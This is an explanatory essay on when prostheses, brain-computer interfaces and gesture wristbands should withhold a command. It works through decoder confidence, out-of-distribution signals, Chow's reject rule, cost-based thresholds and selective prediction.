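# Abstention as a safe default in devices that act on people's signals

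## Devices that act on people's signals, and what abstaining means

A brain-computer interface records activity in a person's brain, infers what the person wants to do, and does it, for example by moving a cursor or closing a robotic hand. A myoelectric prosthesis does the same using the electrical activity of muscles, usually those that remain in an amputated arm. Wristbands that turn small finger movements into computer commands are a newer device of this kind. Each of these devices depends on a decoder, a trained model that estimates what the person intends from the recorded signal.

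Decoders sometimes guess wrong. A designer can let the device act on the best guess anyway, or build it to abstain, which means withholding a command when the evidence for it is too weak or too unlike the decoder's training data. Whether abstaining is the safer default depends on how much harm a wrong movement does compared with a missing one, and on how well the decoder can identify its own bad guesses. It also depends on what the device does when it abstains. A hand that stays still seems to do less damage than one that moves unprompted, but it may already be holding something.

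Muscle-controlled prostheses have been on the market since the 1970s, but brain implants are only now reaching it. China's medical regulator registered an implant called NEO on 13 March 2026. On 13 July, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai fitted the first one sold commercially, to a man whose hand had worked poorly since a car accident ten years earlier (Liu Qiyu, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO records from just outside the membrane around the brain and drives an external device that helps the hand move. In the United States, Elon Musk's implant company, Neuralink, announced in November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, after work with more than 30 participants. The implant remains investigational (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

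### From electrode to motor

*Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control* (Resnik, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a forearm prosthesis with six electrodes in its socket. They pick up the electromyogram (EMG), the small voltages that contracting muscles produce at the skin. The hardware samples each electrode 1,000 times a second. Software divides the signal into 200-millisecond windows that start every 50 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data. For each window, it computes four numbers per electrode, 24 in total: the average size of the signal, the length of the waveform, how often the signal crosses zero and how often its slope changes direction.

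A linear classifier compares those 24 numbers with the patterns it learned earlier and picks one of five outcomes: open the hand, close the hand, turn the wrist one way, turn it the other way, or make no movement. A motor selector switches on the matching motor, and the summed strength of the muscle signals sets its speed. The cycle runs again 50 milliseconds later. *Real-Time EMG Based Pattern Recognition Control for Hand Prostheses*, a 2019 review, gives the same order of steps (segmentation, feature extraction, classification), with each class tied to a specific actuator command.

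The classifier's only data about its wearer comes from a short calibration, which the wearer must repeat every time the prosthesis goes on. The wearer sits in front of a screen and attempts each of the five outcomes twice, for three seconds each time. This produces about half a minute of signal, plus some extra recordings in arm positions where the team saw obvious errors.

Interfaces that read the brain from outside the skull follow the same steps using the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltages that electrodes pick up on the scalp. In motor imagery interfaces, the person imagines moving a hand or a foot, and the decoder looks for the accompanying change in brain rhythms. EEG signals are weak and pick up a lot of noise on the way to the electrode.

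Direct control, the older way of driving a prosthesis, has no trained classifier. An electrode sits over each of two opposing muscles, and each muscle drives the motor in one direction when its signal passes a fixed level. Resnik and colleagues' prosthetist set the level high enough that stray muscle activity would not move the hand. This is a crude way of withholding commands, since the hand stays still both when the muscle is relaxed and when the user tries to close the hand but produces a signal below the level.

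### Closed-set classification

The five-outcome classifier is a closed-set classifier, meaning that it is designed for use only with the classes it was trained on. Someone scratching an ear breaks that assumption. The forearm muscles are active, so the window does not look like the still arm recorded as "no movement" during calibration, but the person does not want the hand to open, close or turn. The classifier must still return one of its five outcomes, so it returns the closest, and a motor may start.

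One might hope that the decoder would at least report low confidence, confidence being the score it attaches to its own guess. The usual formula gives no such guarantee. In the gesture decoder of Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-Set Myoelectric Gesture Recognition via Dual-Perspective Inconsistency Learning*, each known gesture has a prototype, a typical point in the space of features, and the probability of gesture k depends on the distance dₖ from the new window to that prototype:

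p(k) = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−dₙ))

If a window lies at distances 1, 4 and 4 from the prototypes of three gestures, the formula gives the nearest gesture a probability of about 0.91. A strange window much further from everything, at distances 11, 14 and 14, also gets 0.91, because the extra 10 appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities have to add up to one across the known gestures, so they show which gesture fits best compared with the others, but not whether any of them fits at all. Liu and colleagues note that classifiers often assign high confidence to gestures they were not trained on. Their alternative, open-set recognition, requires a decoder to keep two risks low at once: misclassifying known gestures, and labelling an unknown gesture as a known one.

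In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically train EEG decoders on two to five classes, such as left hand, right hand, foot, tongue and rest, and then assume that every later signal matches one of them. Users will do something else at some point, and Mulder and colleagues argue that the device should then prefer inaction.

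Abstention took a while to become a pressing concern, partly because most laboratory interfaces prompt the participant constantly, so a command is always due. Yang, Leung and colleagues remark that such designs avoid the question of whether the person is making a choice. They looked for a signature of choosing in the EEG of twelve students, comparing trials in which a student picked freely between two images with trials in which the instructions fixed the answer. Using brain activity from before any movement began, their best set of features distinguished the two kinds of trial with 86% accuracy on average, with six students above 90% and two at only 60–65%. In both kinds of trial the student was attending to a task, so neither closely resembles the situation of a person who has forgotten about the device.

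### Errors, idleness and two kinds of bad signal

A false action occurs when the device does something the person did not intend. For example, a prosthetic hand might open as its wearer pushes an arm into a coat sleeve. A missed action occurs when the device does nothing even though the person intended a command, such as when the wearer tries to let go of a door handle and the hand stays shut.

The idle state, which researchers also call "no control" or "rest", covers the periods when the person is not trying to control the device, such as an evening of television with a prosthetic hand on. A decoder that classifies a window every 50 milliseconds makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so getting 1% of them wrong would produce 720 errors in an idle hour. Overlapping windows tend to go wrong together, so the errors would come in bursts. A single error might cause only a twitch, but few people would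 keep wearing a hand that twitched through the evening.

One remedy is a dwell time, where the device acts only after the same command has persisted for a set period. In *Detecting the no-control state in self-paced Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Stoica (2012) tested this on recordings of four people who imagined two kinds of movement without any cue, and strongly recommended it. Refractory periods, where the device ignores new commands for a while after carrying one out, did not generalise well to new data.

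An ambiguous input is a signal of a known kind that fits two or more commands about equally well. For example, someone turning a key grips and twists at once, so the signal may resemble "close the hand" as much as "turn the wrist". An unfamiliar input, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD) input in the technical literature, is a signal of a kind absent from the training data, such as the signal from a sneeze if nobody sneezed during calibration.

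The distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar signals follows the one statisticians draw between noise in the data and gaps in what a model has learned. If the signals for grip and twist overlap at the skin, recording more key-turns may never distinguish them, whereas recording some sneezes would make sneezes familiar. Mulder and colleagues say that no good method yet separates the two kinds of uncertainty, and noisy EEG makes even familiar signals look doubtful.

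### Where in the system the abstaining happens

Philosophers discuss neutral answers as suspended judgment, the attitude of someone who has considered a question and neither believes nor disbelieves. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, uses that literature to sort classifiers that can decline to answer. She distinguishes why a system abstains (the input is ambiguous or is an outlier, her term for an unfamiliar input) from where in the system the abstention occurs.

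In what Schuster calls attached abstention, a separate component, the rejector, decides whether to abstain. The rejector can run before the predictor and check whether a new input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the predictor never runs. This works well for unfamiliar inputs, because spotting an outlier requires no knowledge of the classes, but poorly for ambiguous ones, because ambiguity depends on where the trained model's class boundaries lie.

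The rejector can also come after the predictor. The predictor then produces its guess as usual, and the rejector discards the guess if the predictor's confidence is below a threshold. Discarding one output like this is called rejection. The prosthesis decoder in *Adaptive Windowing Framework for Surface Electromyogram-Based Pattern Recognition System for Transradial Amputees* (Al-Timemy, Bugmann and Escudero, 2018) estimates a probability for each movement and outputs one only if its probability is high enough.

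In merged abstention, the classifier learns to abstain while it learns to classify, with "abstain" as one more possible output. The simplest way to do this is to label some training examples "abstain" by hand. The other way keeps the labels and changes the penalty during training. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and abstaining something in between, say 0.2. The classifier then learns which regions of the input have a lower expected penalty for abstaining than for answering. The abstention penalty determines how large those regions are.

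Labelling by hand requires someone to foresee what a case for abstention looks like, and this weakness matters a great deal for wearable devices. Schuster notes that often nobody can foresee this, because inputs that are hard for the algorithm may look easy to a human expert, and vice versa.

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband, developed at Meta, that has 48 electrode pins and recognises nine finger and thumb gestures. The team collected gesture recordings from 4,900 people, and about a third of the material shows movements the wristband should ignore, such as finger snaps, flicks and typing on a keyboard. Gestures occur in only about 6% of the samples. The network gives each of the nine gestures its own probability, so all nine can be low at once, and in the offline tests the software registered a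 gesture only when its probability rose above 0.35. The wristband thus combines training on examples of non-commands with a threshold after the predictor. Even a dataset this large, however, cannot include everything people do with their hands.

Schuster distinguishes kinds of abstention by the question they answer. A classifier with a rejector attached handles two questions, "What does the person want?" and "Is that answer certain enough?", and its abstention answers only the second. The predictor may well have selected "open the hand", with the rejector blocking the result. Suspended judgment, by contrast, is a response to the first question. So is merged abstention, which Schuster prefers, partly because she thinks such systems are better placed to explain their abstentions. She has reservations about the hand-labelled kind, where "abstain" has become one of the defined answers and no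 longer expresses neutrality between them.

For a device the preference is less clear. An attached threshold is a single number that a clinician could raise or lower for one wearer without retraining anything, and the blocked guess remains available to compare with the next window. But the reservation about labels also applies here, because "no movement" in a prosthesis is an ordinary trained class. *A real-time comparison between direct control, sequential pattern recognition control and simultaneous pattern recognition control* describes a typical training session, in which the participant performs "no motion" on request alongside opening the hand, closing it and bending the wrist. When the decoder selects that class, it is predicting that the person wants the hand still, which is different from abstaining even though the hand looks the same in both cases.

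### Five ways of doing nothing

Schuster deals with classifiers that issue labels and sets aside machines that act physically. A diagnostic program can output "I don't know" and leave the matter to a physician. A prosthesis usually has nobody to defer to, and its motor will be in some state during the next 50 milliseconds whatever the decoder outputs. So an observer who reports that "the device did nothing" might mean any of the following.

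| What happened | What the decoder had to go on | What the device does next |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised rest | A clear match with "no movement" | Starts no motor |
| It rejected an ambiguous signal | Two or more commands nearly tied | Starts no motor, in most designs |
| It rejected an unfamiliar signal | A window unlike all the training data | Starts no motor, in most designs |
| It held the previous command | No acceptable new output | Carries on with whatever it was doing |
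| It entered a fallback state | A signal that the device no longer follows | Goes to a condition its designers chose in advance |

Only the second and third rows describe abstention in the strict sense. They look identical to the wearer but call for different responses. After an ambiguous signal, it is worth trying again with a more distinct movement. After an unfamiliar one, trying again may produce the same signal, and the better remedy is to record more varied training data or check whether an electrode has slipped. If the device doesn't indicate which occurred, the wearer may keep repeating a gesture that won't work.

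A device that holds its previous command continues what it was doing, so a cursor at rest stays still, while a moving powered wheelchair keeps driving.

A fallback state lasts longer than a rejection. A rejection applies to one window of the signal, and the device may act on the next one. In a fallback state, the device stops following the person's signal until something restores control, such as a restart or a recalibration. A device can also respond to a faulty signal more mildly. The prosthesis that Resnik and colleagues tested includes a module that detects abnormal electrode readings. If one electrode is faulty, the software leaves out its features and continues classifying with those from the other electrodes.

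### The hand and the glass

Someone wearing a prosthetic hand might pick up a full glass and then listen to somebody across the table. Their forearm muscles relax, and the decoder classifies one window of muscle signal after another as "no movement". Whether the hand keeps its grip on the glass depends on how it is designed to respond to that output, which is a separate decision from how the decoder works.

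In the prosthesis of Resnik and colleagues, muscle activity sets the speed of the motor. Without a command, the motor stops and the hand keeps hold of a glass it is holding, provided the gears do not slip back under the load. If muscle activity set the force of the grip instead, relaxing the muscles would reduce the force to zero and the glass would fall. If the first kind of hand were designed to hold the last command, and that command was "close", the motor would keep closing the hand until it stalled or the glass broke.

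All three designs could accurately be described as doing nothing when the signal is unclear. But "no new command" and "no force" are different defaults, and the word "abstain" alone in a specification doesn't settle which one is meant. The right choice depends on the situation. If the hand has closed on a child's fingers, for example, the design that lets go is better.

Computer input has a milder version of the problem, in which the same cautious threshold that prevents one unwanted action can prolong another. Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband detects a pinch as two events, a press and a release, and the interface treats the time between them as a hold. A release counts only after a press. If the software misses the press, nothing starts, but if it misses the release, the hold continues and the wearer may keep dragging a file after opening their hand.

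### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security engineers faced a related choice decades ago and made refusal the default. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, a system grants access to a file only where a rule explicitly permits it. If designers forget a permission, a legitimate user cannot get in, and somebody soon notices. In a system that grants everything no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition lets the wrong people in, and that may go unnoticed in normal use. A prosthesis that moves only on positive evidence of a command applies the same principle, so its designers don't have to list every scratch and sneeze it should ignore. The analogy is imperfect because the wearer usually notices a false action straight away, which makes hidden failures less of a concern. Also, refusing a request leaves the file unchanged, whereas stopping the motor keeps a held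 glass in place only in some prosthetic hands.

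## The argument for inaction by default and the costs it rests on

Security engineers made refusal the default because they judged one kind of mistake to be worse than the other. The case for a prosthesis or brain-computer interface that does nothing when in doubt depends on a similar judgement, along with some assumptions about signals and about what happens to a person when a device stays still. It has five premises:

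1. In everyday use, the device will receive signals unlike anything in its training data.
2. The device can detect when this happens.
3. A false action usually costs more than a missed one.
4. Doing nothing leaves the person safe and able to try again.
5. No third option, such as asking the person to confirm, does better.

The conclusion is that the device should do nothing when the signal is unclear or unfamiliar.

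Researchers can test the premises about unfamiliar signals and their detection against recordings. The premises about costs and safety depend on the device. The same decoder could drive a cursor or a wheelchair, and for some devices a missed action can be fatal. Whether a third option does better depends on what engineers have built so far.

### How secure the premises are

Devices will receive unfamiliar signals, since people scratch and sneeze. For brain interfaces, *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds inner speech, shifts of attention and reactions to sudden events, any of which can resemble a deliberate attempt at control. *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* (Robertson, Englehart and Scheme, 2019) lists slower-acting causes that also affect prostheses: electrodes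 that shift on the skin, changes in arm position, and muscle signals that vary from day to day.

Detection is less certain, and it comes in degrees. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies systems that act only above a confidence threshold and otherwise fall back on a safe default. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if decisions in any band of confidence scores are no more accurate than those at all higher scores taken together. In Doku's tests on film ratings, a confidence score based on the number of past observations broke this condition as often as random abstention did once tastes had drifted. Doku did not test wearable devices, but a prosthesis whose electrodes have slipped since calibration is in a similar position, because its training data no longer match the signal it receives.

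Robertson and colleagues also give the main reason to think that false actions are worse than missed ones. When a prosthesis makes a wrong movement, the wearer has to notice it, work out which movement would reverse it, make that movement and then resume the original task. The decoder may also misread the correction, and then the wearer has to make another. If the hand stays still instead, the wearer has nothing to reverse and can try again.

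The argument for inaction by default is plausible, but the cost of false actions is difficult to measure. Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, asked twenty prosthesis users to move their arms without operating the hand, and counted how often it moved anyway. They also recorded how the participants reached for a cylinder, turned it and slid it into a tube. Unwanted or incorrect responses were associated with worse results on almost all measures of movement and gaze. However, a loose socket can make a hand move unprompted or stop it responding, so the correlation does not isolate the cost of false actions. An earlier paper by the same team found no link between performance on this task and how much people used their prostheses in daily life.

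In at least one device, a third option does better than either abstaining or acting on the signal as it is, contrary to the argument's premise. *Automatic artefact removal in a self-paced hybrid brain-computer interface system* (Yong, Fatourechi and colleagues, 2012) describes a keyboard on which the user points with their eyes and clicks with a brain signal. Eye movements contaminate the EEG, so the device could reject the contaminated stretches, ignore the contamination or try to remove it. On recordings from seven people, removing it let the system detect 44.7% of intended clicks, with two false clicks a minute. The paper reports this detection rate as 20.1% higher than when the contamination was ignored and 33.6% higher than with rejection. Rejection did worst because it left the keyboard unresponsive for much of the time.

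### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose the decoder's best guess is "close the hand". Let p be the probability that the person intends that command, F the harm from a false action and M the harm from a missed one. Assume for now that a person who does not intend that command intends no command at all.

| | The person wants the hand to close | The person wants nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The hand closes | 0 | F |
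| The hand stays still | M | 0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. Here the two expected costs are:

Acting: (1 − p)F

Abstaining: pM

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the device should act only if

p > F/(F + M)

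If a false action is nine times as bad as a missed one (F = 9, M = 1), the threshold for acting is 0.9. At p = 0.8, the expected cost is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for acting and 0.8 for abstaining, so the hand should stay still even though the guess is probably right. If the costs are reversed (F = 1, M = 9), as they might be for a button that calls a nurse, the threshold falls to 0.1. At p = 0.2, the expected cost is 0.8 for acting and 1.8 for abstaining, so the device should act even though the guess is probably wrong. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5.

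The derivation supports inaction only because of the costs F and M, so anyone who favours inaction by default is making a claim about those costs.

The person may, of course, want a different command. Someone turning a key might produce a signal that gives "close the hand" a probability of 0.6 and "turn the wrist" 0.3, with a remaining 0.1 for wanting nothing. If the hand closes when the person wanted the wrist to turn, they suffer a false action and still don't get the turn, so the cost is F + M. If the device abstains, they miss the turn as well. Writing q for the probability that the person wants some other command, the expected costs are:

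Acting: (1 − p − q)F + q(F + M) = (1 − p)F + qM

Abstaining: (p + q)M = pM + qM

The device misses the wrist turn whether it closes the hand or stays still, so qM appears on both sides and cancels, and the threshold does not change. With F = 9 and M = 1, closing the hand on the key-turner's signal has an expected cost of 3.9, compared with 0.9 for staying still.

The cancellation depends on an unwanted movement being equally bad whatever the person wanted instead, which is not always the case. Opening the hand by mistake is worse for someone who was trying to tilt a full glass than for someone with an empty hand. A designer can partly account for this by giving each command its own F, so that opening requires more certainty than closing.

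A designer can also easily count the same loss twice. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline, the situation just before the decision. Inaction then counts as zero, and a correct action counts as a benefit. If a miss only means that the person forgoes this benefit, the threshold is the same as before. But a designer who counted M both as a loss for each miss and as a gain for each success would get F/(F + 2M), which lowers the threshold in the nine-to-one case from 0.9 to about 0.82.

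Finally, the rule works only if p is a real probability. The strange window that scored 0.91 in the earlier example would pass a threshold of 0.9, and the hand would move.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for withholding an answer is much older than these devices. C. K. Chow introduced it in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the version that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give, the penalties are those of merged abstention, with c as the cost of abstaining. If the most probable answer has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and abstaining costs c. The system should therefore answer only if

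p > 1 − c

With the earlier penalty of 0.2 for rejecting, c, the classifier answers only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep c below 0.5, so rejecting is always better than answering when the chance of being right is below even.

Chow's rule looks like the device rule in different notation, but it penalizes every abstention. That makes sense for a machine that reads printed characters, because every character has a correct reading and somebody has to supply it if the machine doesn't. A prosthetic hand, however, has no command to detect for much of the day. Abstaining does no harm while its wearer is watching television, so the device rule applies the penalty M only if the person wanted something.

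The difference matters most when misses are serious. Suppose a missed action is as bad as a false one. If a designer sets Chow's c to 1 to reflect this, the threshold becomes zero and the device never abstains, so a prosthetic hand keeps moving while its wearer watches television. The device rule gives a threshold of 0.5, which keeps the hand still as long as the decoder gives every command a low probability.

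The device rule follows from Chow's rule if the cost of abstaining varies with the input x. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with such a cost, c(x). In the simple case, where the person wants either the guessed command or nothing, the expected cost of abstaining is pM. Dividing by F, so that a false action costs 1, gives c(x) = pM/F. Chow's condition becomes p > 1 − pM/F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M). The cost of abstaining shrinks towards zero as the command becomes less likely.

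Unfamiliar signals need a further term. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give separate costs to rejecting a familiar input, acting on an unfamiliar one and correctly rejecting an unfamiliar one. Let A be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, and B the extra cost of acting on an unfamiliar input compared with rejecting it. The best policy is to act when

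r + B × π/(1 − π) × g < A

Here r is the expected cost of the guess if the input is familiar, π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and g is the signal's likelihood among unfamiliar inputs divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. In an example with A = 0.1, B = 1 and π = 0.2, a guess has a 5% chance of being wrong if the signal is familiar. If the signal is ten times as likely among familiar inputs (g = 0.1), the left side is 0.075 and the device acts. If it is equally likely among both (g = 1), the left side is 0.30 and the device abstains, although the guess's chance of being wrong on a familiar signal is still 5%. The rule puts ambiguity and unfamiliarity on one scale, but a designer has to estimate g for signals that nobody has recorded.

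### Errors per hour

Liu, Li and colleagues designed an interface that examines the latest two seconds of EEG and updates its decision every 0.125 seconds, or 28,800 times an hour. At that rate, a decoder that classified 99.9% of idle windows correctly would still produce a false command in about 29 windows during an idle hour.

The overlap between windows would again group these errors into bursts. Each instant of EEG lies inside 16 consecutive windows, so if a swallow misled every window that contained it, 29 false windows an hour would form about two bursts. If the errors were unrelated, they would cause about 29 separate false actions. A per-window error rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, though the user would experience them very differently.

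Designers can make an action depend on several classifications of a signal rather than one. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* (2024), Candrea, Shah and colleagues tested an implant that let a man with the nerve disease ALS type by attempting to grasp. The decoder classified his brain activity as "rest" or "grasp" every 100 milliseconds, but the software clicked only when enough of the last seven results were "grasp". A one-second refractory period after each click kept one long grasp from producing several clicks.

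Older scalp systems had difficulty staying inactive while the user was idle. Bashashati, Ward and Birch (2007), in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*, worked with a detector that made 16 decisions a second. At that speed, a false-positive rate of 1% per decision produces a false positive roughly every six seconds, and in their experience even 1% was too high for most practical uses. An earlier version of the detector identified only 41% of attempted finger movements at the 1% rate. It identified almost all of them at 5%, which produces a false positive about every 1.25 seconds.

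Counts of separate events are lower, but still not low. *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* reports that comparable self-paced systems made between 0.5 and 2.8 false detections a minute while detecting 67–85% of intended movements. That is 30 to 168 false detections an hour, so 29 separate false actions an hour would be about the same as the lowest of these rates.

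Suppose someone issues 36 commands an hour, each lasting a second, so that about 1% of windows contain a command. With F = 9 and M = 1, the 29 false actions at these rates cost 261 units, while a device that was switched off would miss all 36 commands, for a total of only 36 units. The person would therefore be better off without the device, even if it caught every command. If the false windows formed two bursts, each counted as one false action, their total would be 18 units, and the device would be worth using as long as it caught more than half the commands.

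Calibration sessions contain far more deliberate movement than ordinary life, so a decoder trained on them will overestimate p, the probability that a window of signal contains a command. Elkan's correction for this is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose half the training windows contained a command and the decoder outputs p = 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one window in a hundred contains a command in daily use, the odds should be 99 times lower, at 19 to 99, which brings p down to about 0.16. For the corrected p to reach 0.9, the decoder would have to output about 0.999.

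Even if false actions and missed ones are equally bad, a device should stay still at a probability of 0.16. Part of the case for inaction therefore follows from how seldom people want anything from the device. Elkan's correction assumes that idle signals in daily life look like those in training, but signals from an evening of laughing and eating probably look rather different from those recorded while someone sits quietly in a clinic.

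### What a miss costs

The premise that the person can try again is what keeps M small. If the device rejects each attempt independently with probability r, the average number of attempts needed to get a command through is

1/(1 − r)

This is 1.25 attempts when the device rejects a fifth of them, 2 when it rejects half and 10 when it rejects nine tenths.

A decoder can reject one window of signal and still accept the attempt. If the person holds the command for a second and the decoder updates every 0.125 seconds, it has eight chances to accept the command, and rejecting the first window adds a delay of only an eighth of a second. Suppose a false click takes three seconds to undo and lost time is the only harm. The threshold for accepting a single window is then 3/(3 + 0.125) = 0.96. Rapid, automatic retries therefore favor a very cautious device, as long as the next window has a fair chance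 of being clearer.

A retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt, because many causes of rejection, such as a tired muscle or a shifted electrode, persist. If a prosthetic hand rejects 10% of attempts on nine days out of ten, and 99% on the tenth because an electrode is out of place, its average rejection rate across days is about 19%. If every attempt had that same chance of rejection, a command would take 1.2 attempts on average. The true average is 11, because commands on the bad day take 100 attempts each on average. In practice, the wearer would take the hand off long before making 100 attempts.

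Candrea and colleagues saw a problem of this kind. Their participant's decoder worked for about three months without retraining, until his brain signals temporarily changed less strongly during a grasp, which interrupted its use. The team fixed this by training a new decoder on less than 15 minutes of data, and it performed about as well as the old one.

Persistent rejection also makes the threshold that produced it too high. After one rejection, the person needs another 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. If each attempt adds 1 unit to M, M is 1/(1 − r) rather than 1. With F = 9 and r = 0.1, M is about 1.1 and the threshold is 0.89. With r = 0.9, M is 10 and the threshold drops to 0.47. By the same rule, a device that rejects nearly everything should lower its threshold. Finding out what has gone wrong would be better still, because if an electrode has slipped, p is unreliable too.

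### Unknown costs

An obvious objection is that F and M are unknown. Franc and colleagues concede that such costs are difficult to set in practice, partly because they come in different physical units. A broken glass, ten seconds of delay and an embarrassing moment at dinner cannot be measured in a common unit. The costs also change from moment to moment, since a hand twitch that is harmless on an armrest is dangerous near a hot pan.

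The reply is that designers cannot avoid the question by leaving the costs out. Elkan shows that, with two options and two possible states, only one number derived from the costs affects the decision, and that number is the threshold. Anyone who fixes a threshold t therefore behaves as if

F/M = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.9 is right when a false action is nine times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 0.5 is right when the two are equally bad. If the scores of Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband were true probabilities, its threshold of 0.35 would imply that missing a gesture is nearly twice as bad as registering a false one.

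A threshold reveals how much worse a designer considers a false action than a missed one only if the decoder's confidence is well calibrated. Otherwise, designers may not know what trade-off they have chosen. Robertson and colleagues report that the best thresholds for one common type of classifier were 0.97 for able-bodied users and 0.90 for amputees, while another type performed best between 0.60 and 0.75. Taken literally, 0.97 implies that a false action is 32 times as bad as a missed one, and 0.60 implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. The harm to users is unlikely to depend that much on the software, so the first classifier probably gives inflated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the related point that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

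Some methods limit errors or rejections instead of assigning a penalty to each. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), for example, caps the share of each class that a system may reject. A cap is often easier to discuss with a user, but someone still has to choose it, and a tighter cap on rejections means accepting more errors.

A rough idea of the relative costs of false and missed actions is often enough to choose a threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) discusses cases where all that matters is whether the cost ratio is above or below a crossing point. Suppose a prosthesis makes 20 false actions and 5 missed ones a day at a low threshold, and 8 false and 29 missed at a high one. The high threshold prevents 12 false actions but adds 24 missed ones, so it is better if a false action is more than twice as bad as a missed one. A wearer may well be able to judge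 whether it is, even if they could never put a figure on either mistake.

Moment-to-moment variation is harder to deal with. A threshold could rise when the hand is holding something, but the device would need to sense that it was. Candrea and colleagues' participant used different settings for different tasks. On a medical communication board, the software clicked only when ten out of ten results were "grasp", whereas his speller at first required seven out of seven. According to the preprint, the team later lowered this to four out of seven because he preferred a more sensitive speller, even with more false clicks. A false click on a speller may enter a wrong letter, but on a medical board it could bring a carer with the wrong kind of help.

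## Selective prediction: how a classifier decides when not to answer

Selective prediction, also called selective classification, is the branch of machine learning that measures trade-offs like the one between false clicks and missed clicks. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor, such as a prosthesis's decoder, makes each guess, and the selection function accepts or rejects it.

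### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the selection function accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs.

Suppose a decoder issues 1,000 commands, of which 100 are wrong. A designer adds a threshold that rejects the 200 commands with the lowest confidence, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are correct. Coverage is now 800/1,000, or 80%. The 800 accepted commands include 40 errors, so the selective risk has fallen from 10% to 5%.

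The threshold halves the error rate and prevents 60 false actions, but it also blocks 140 commands that the person wanted. If F is the harm from a false action and M is the harm from a missed command, the threshold reduces total harm when 60F is greater than 140M, which means a false action must be more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a missed command.

Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores were random, the curve would be flat, because rejecting 200 commands at random would remove about 20 errors and leave about 80 in the other 800, which is still 10%. With perfect scores, the 100 wrong commands would be rejected first, and the risk would reach zero at 90% coverage. At 80% coverage, the decoder in the example is halfway between these two cases.

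Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from the perfect curve the selective classification gap, and show that five sources of error limit its size. Some inputs are so ambiguous that no classifier could reliably get them right. The model may be too simple for the task, or its confidence scores may rank its guesses in the wrong order. There may be too little test data to place the threshold accurately. The fifth source is practical failures, such as incomplete training or inputs that have changed since training. A better confidence score corrects only the ordering.

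### Scoring confidence

The most common confidence score is the probability of the top guess. Another is the margin, the difference between the top two probabilities. A third is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the options, so that low entropy means high confidence. These scores can disagree about which of two signals to reject first:

| | Close the hand | Turn the wrist | Open the hand | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
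|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Signal B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

Signal A looks safer by top probability and entropy, while signal B looks slightly safer by margin. The choice of score can matter for a hand with five outcomes, but it makes no difference for a decoder that only distinguishes "click" from "rest", because all three scores rank signals in the same order when there are only two classes.

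All three scores come from the output of a single network, so a network that is confidently wrong will get a high score from each of them. A partial remedy is an ensemble, in which the designer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their outputs. This lowers the confidence wherever the networks disagree. When Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method they tried. But the device must then run five networks for every decision, which is a serious drawback in a battery-powered hand. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, avoids training several networks by comparing one network's predictions from different stages of its training.

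### Correct order and correct probabilities

A decoder is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the guesses with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, groups guesses by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct guesses, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose half of a decoder's guesses have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% are right, while the other half average 0.70 and 70% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

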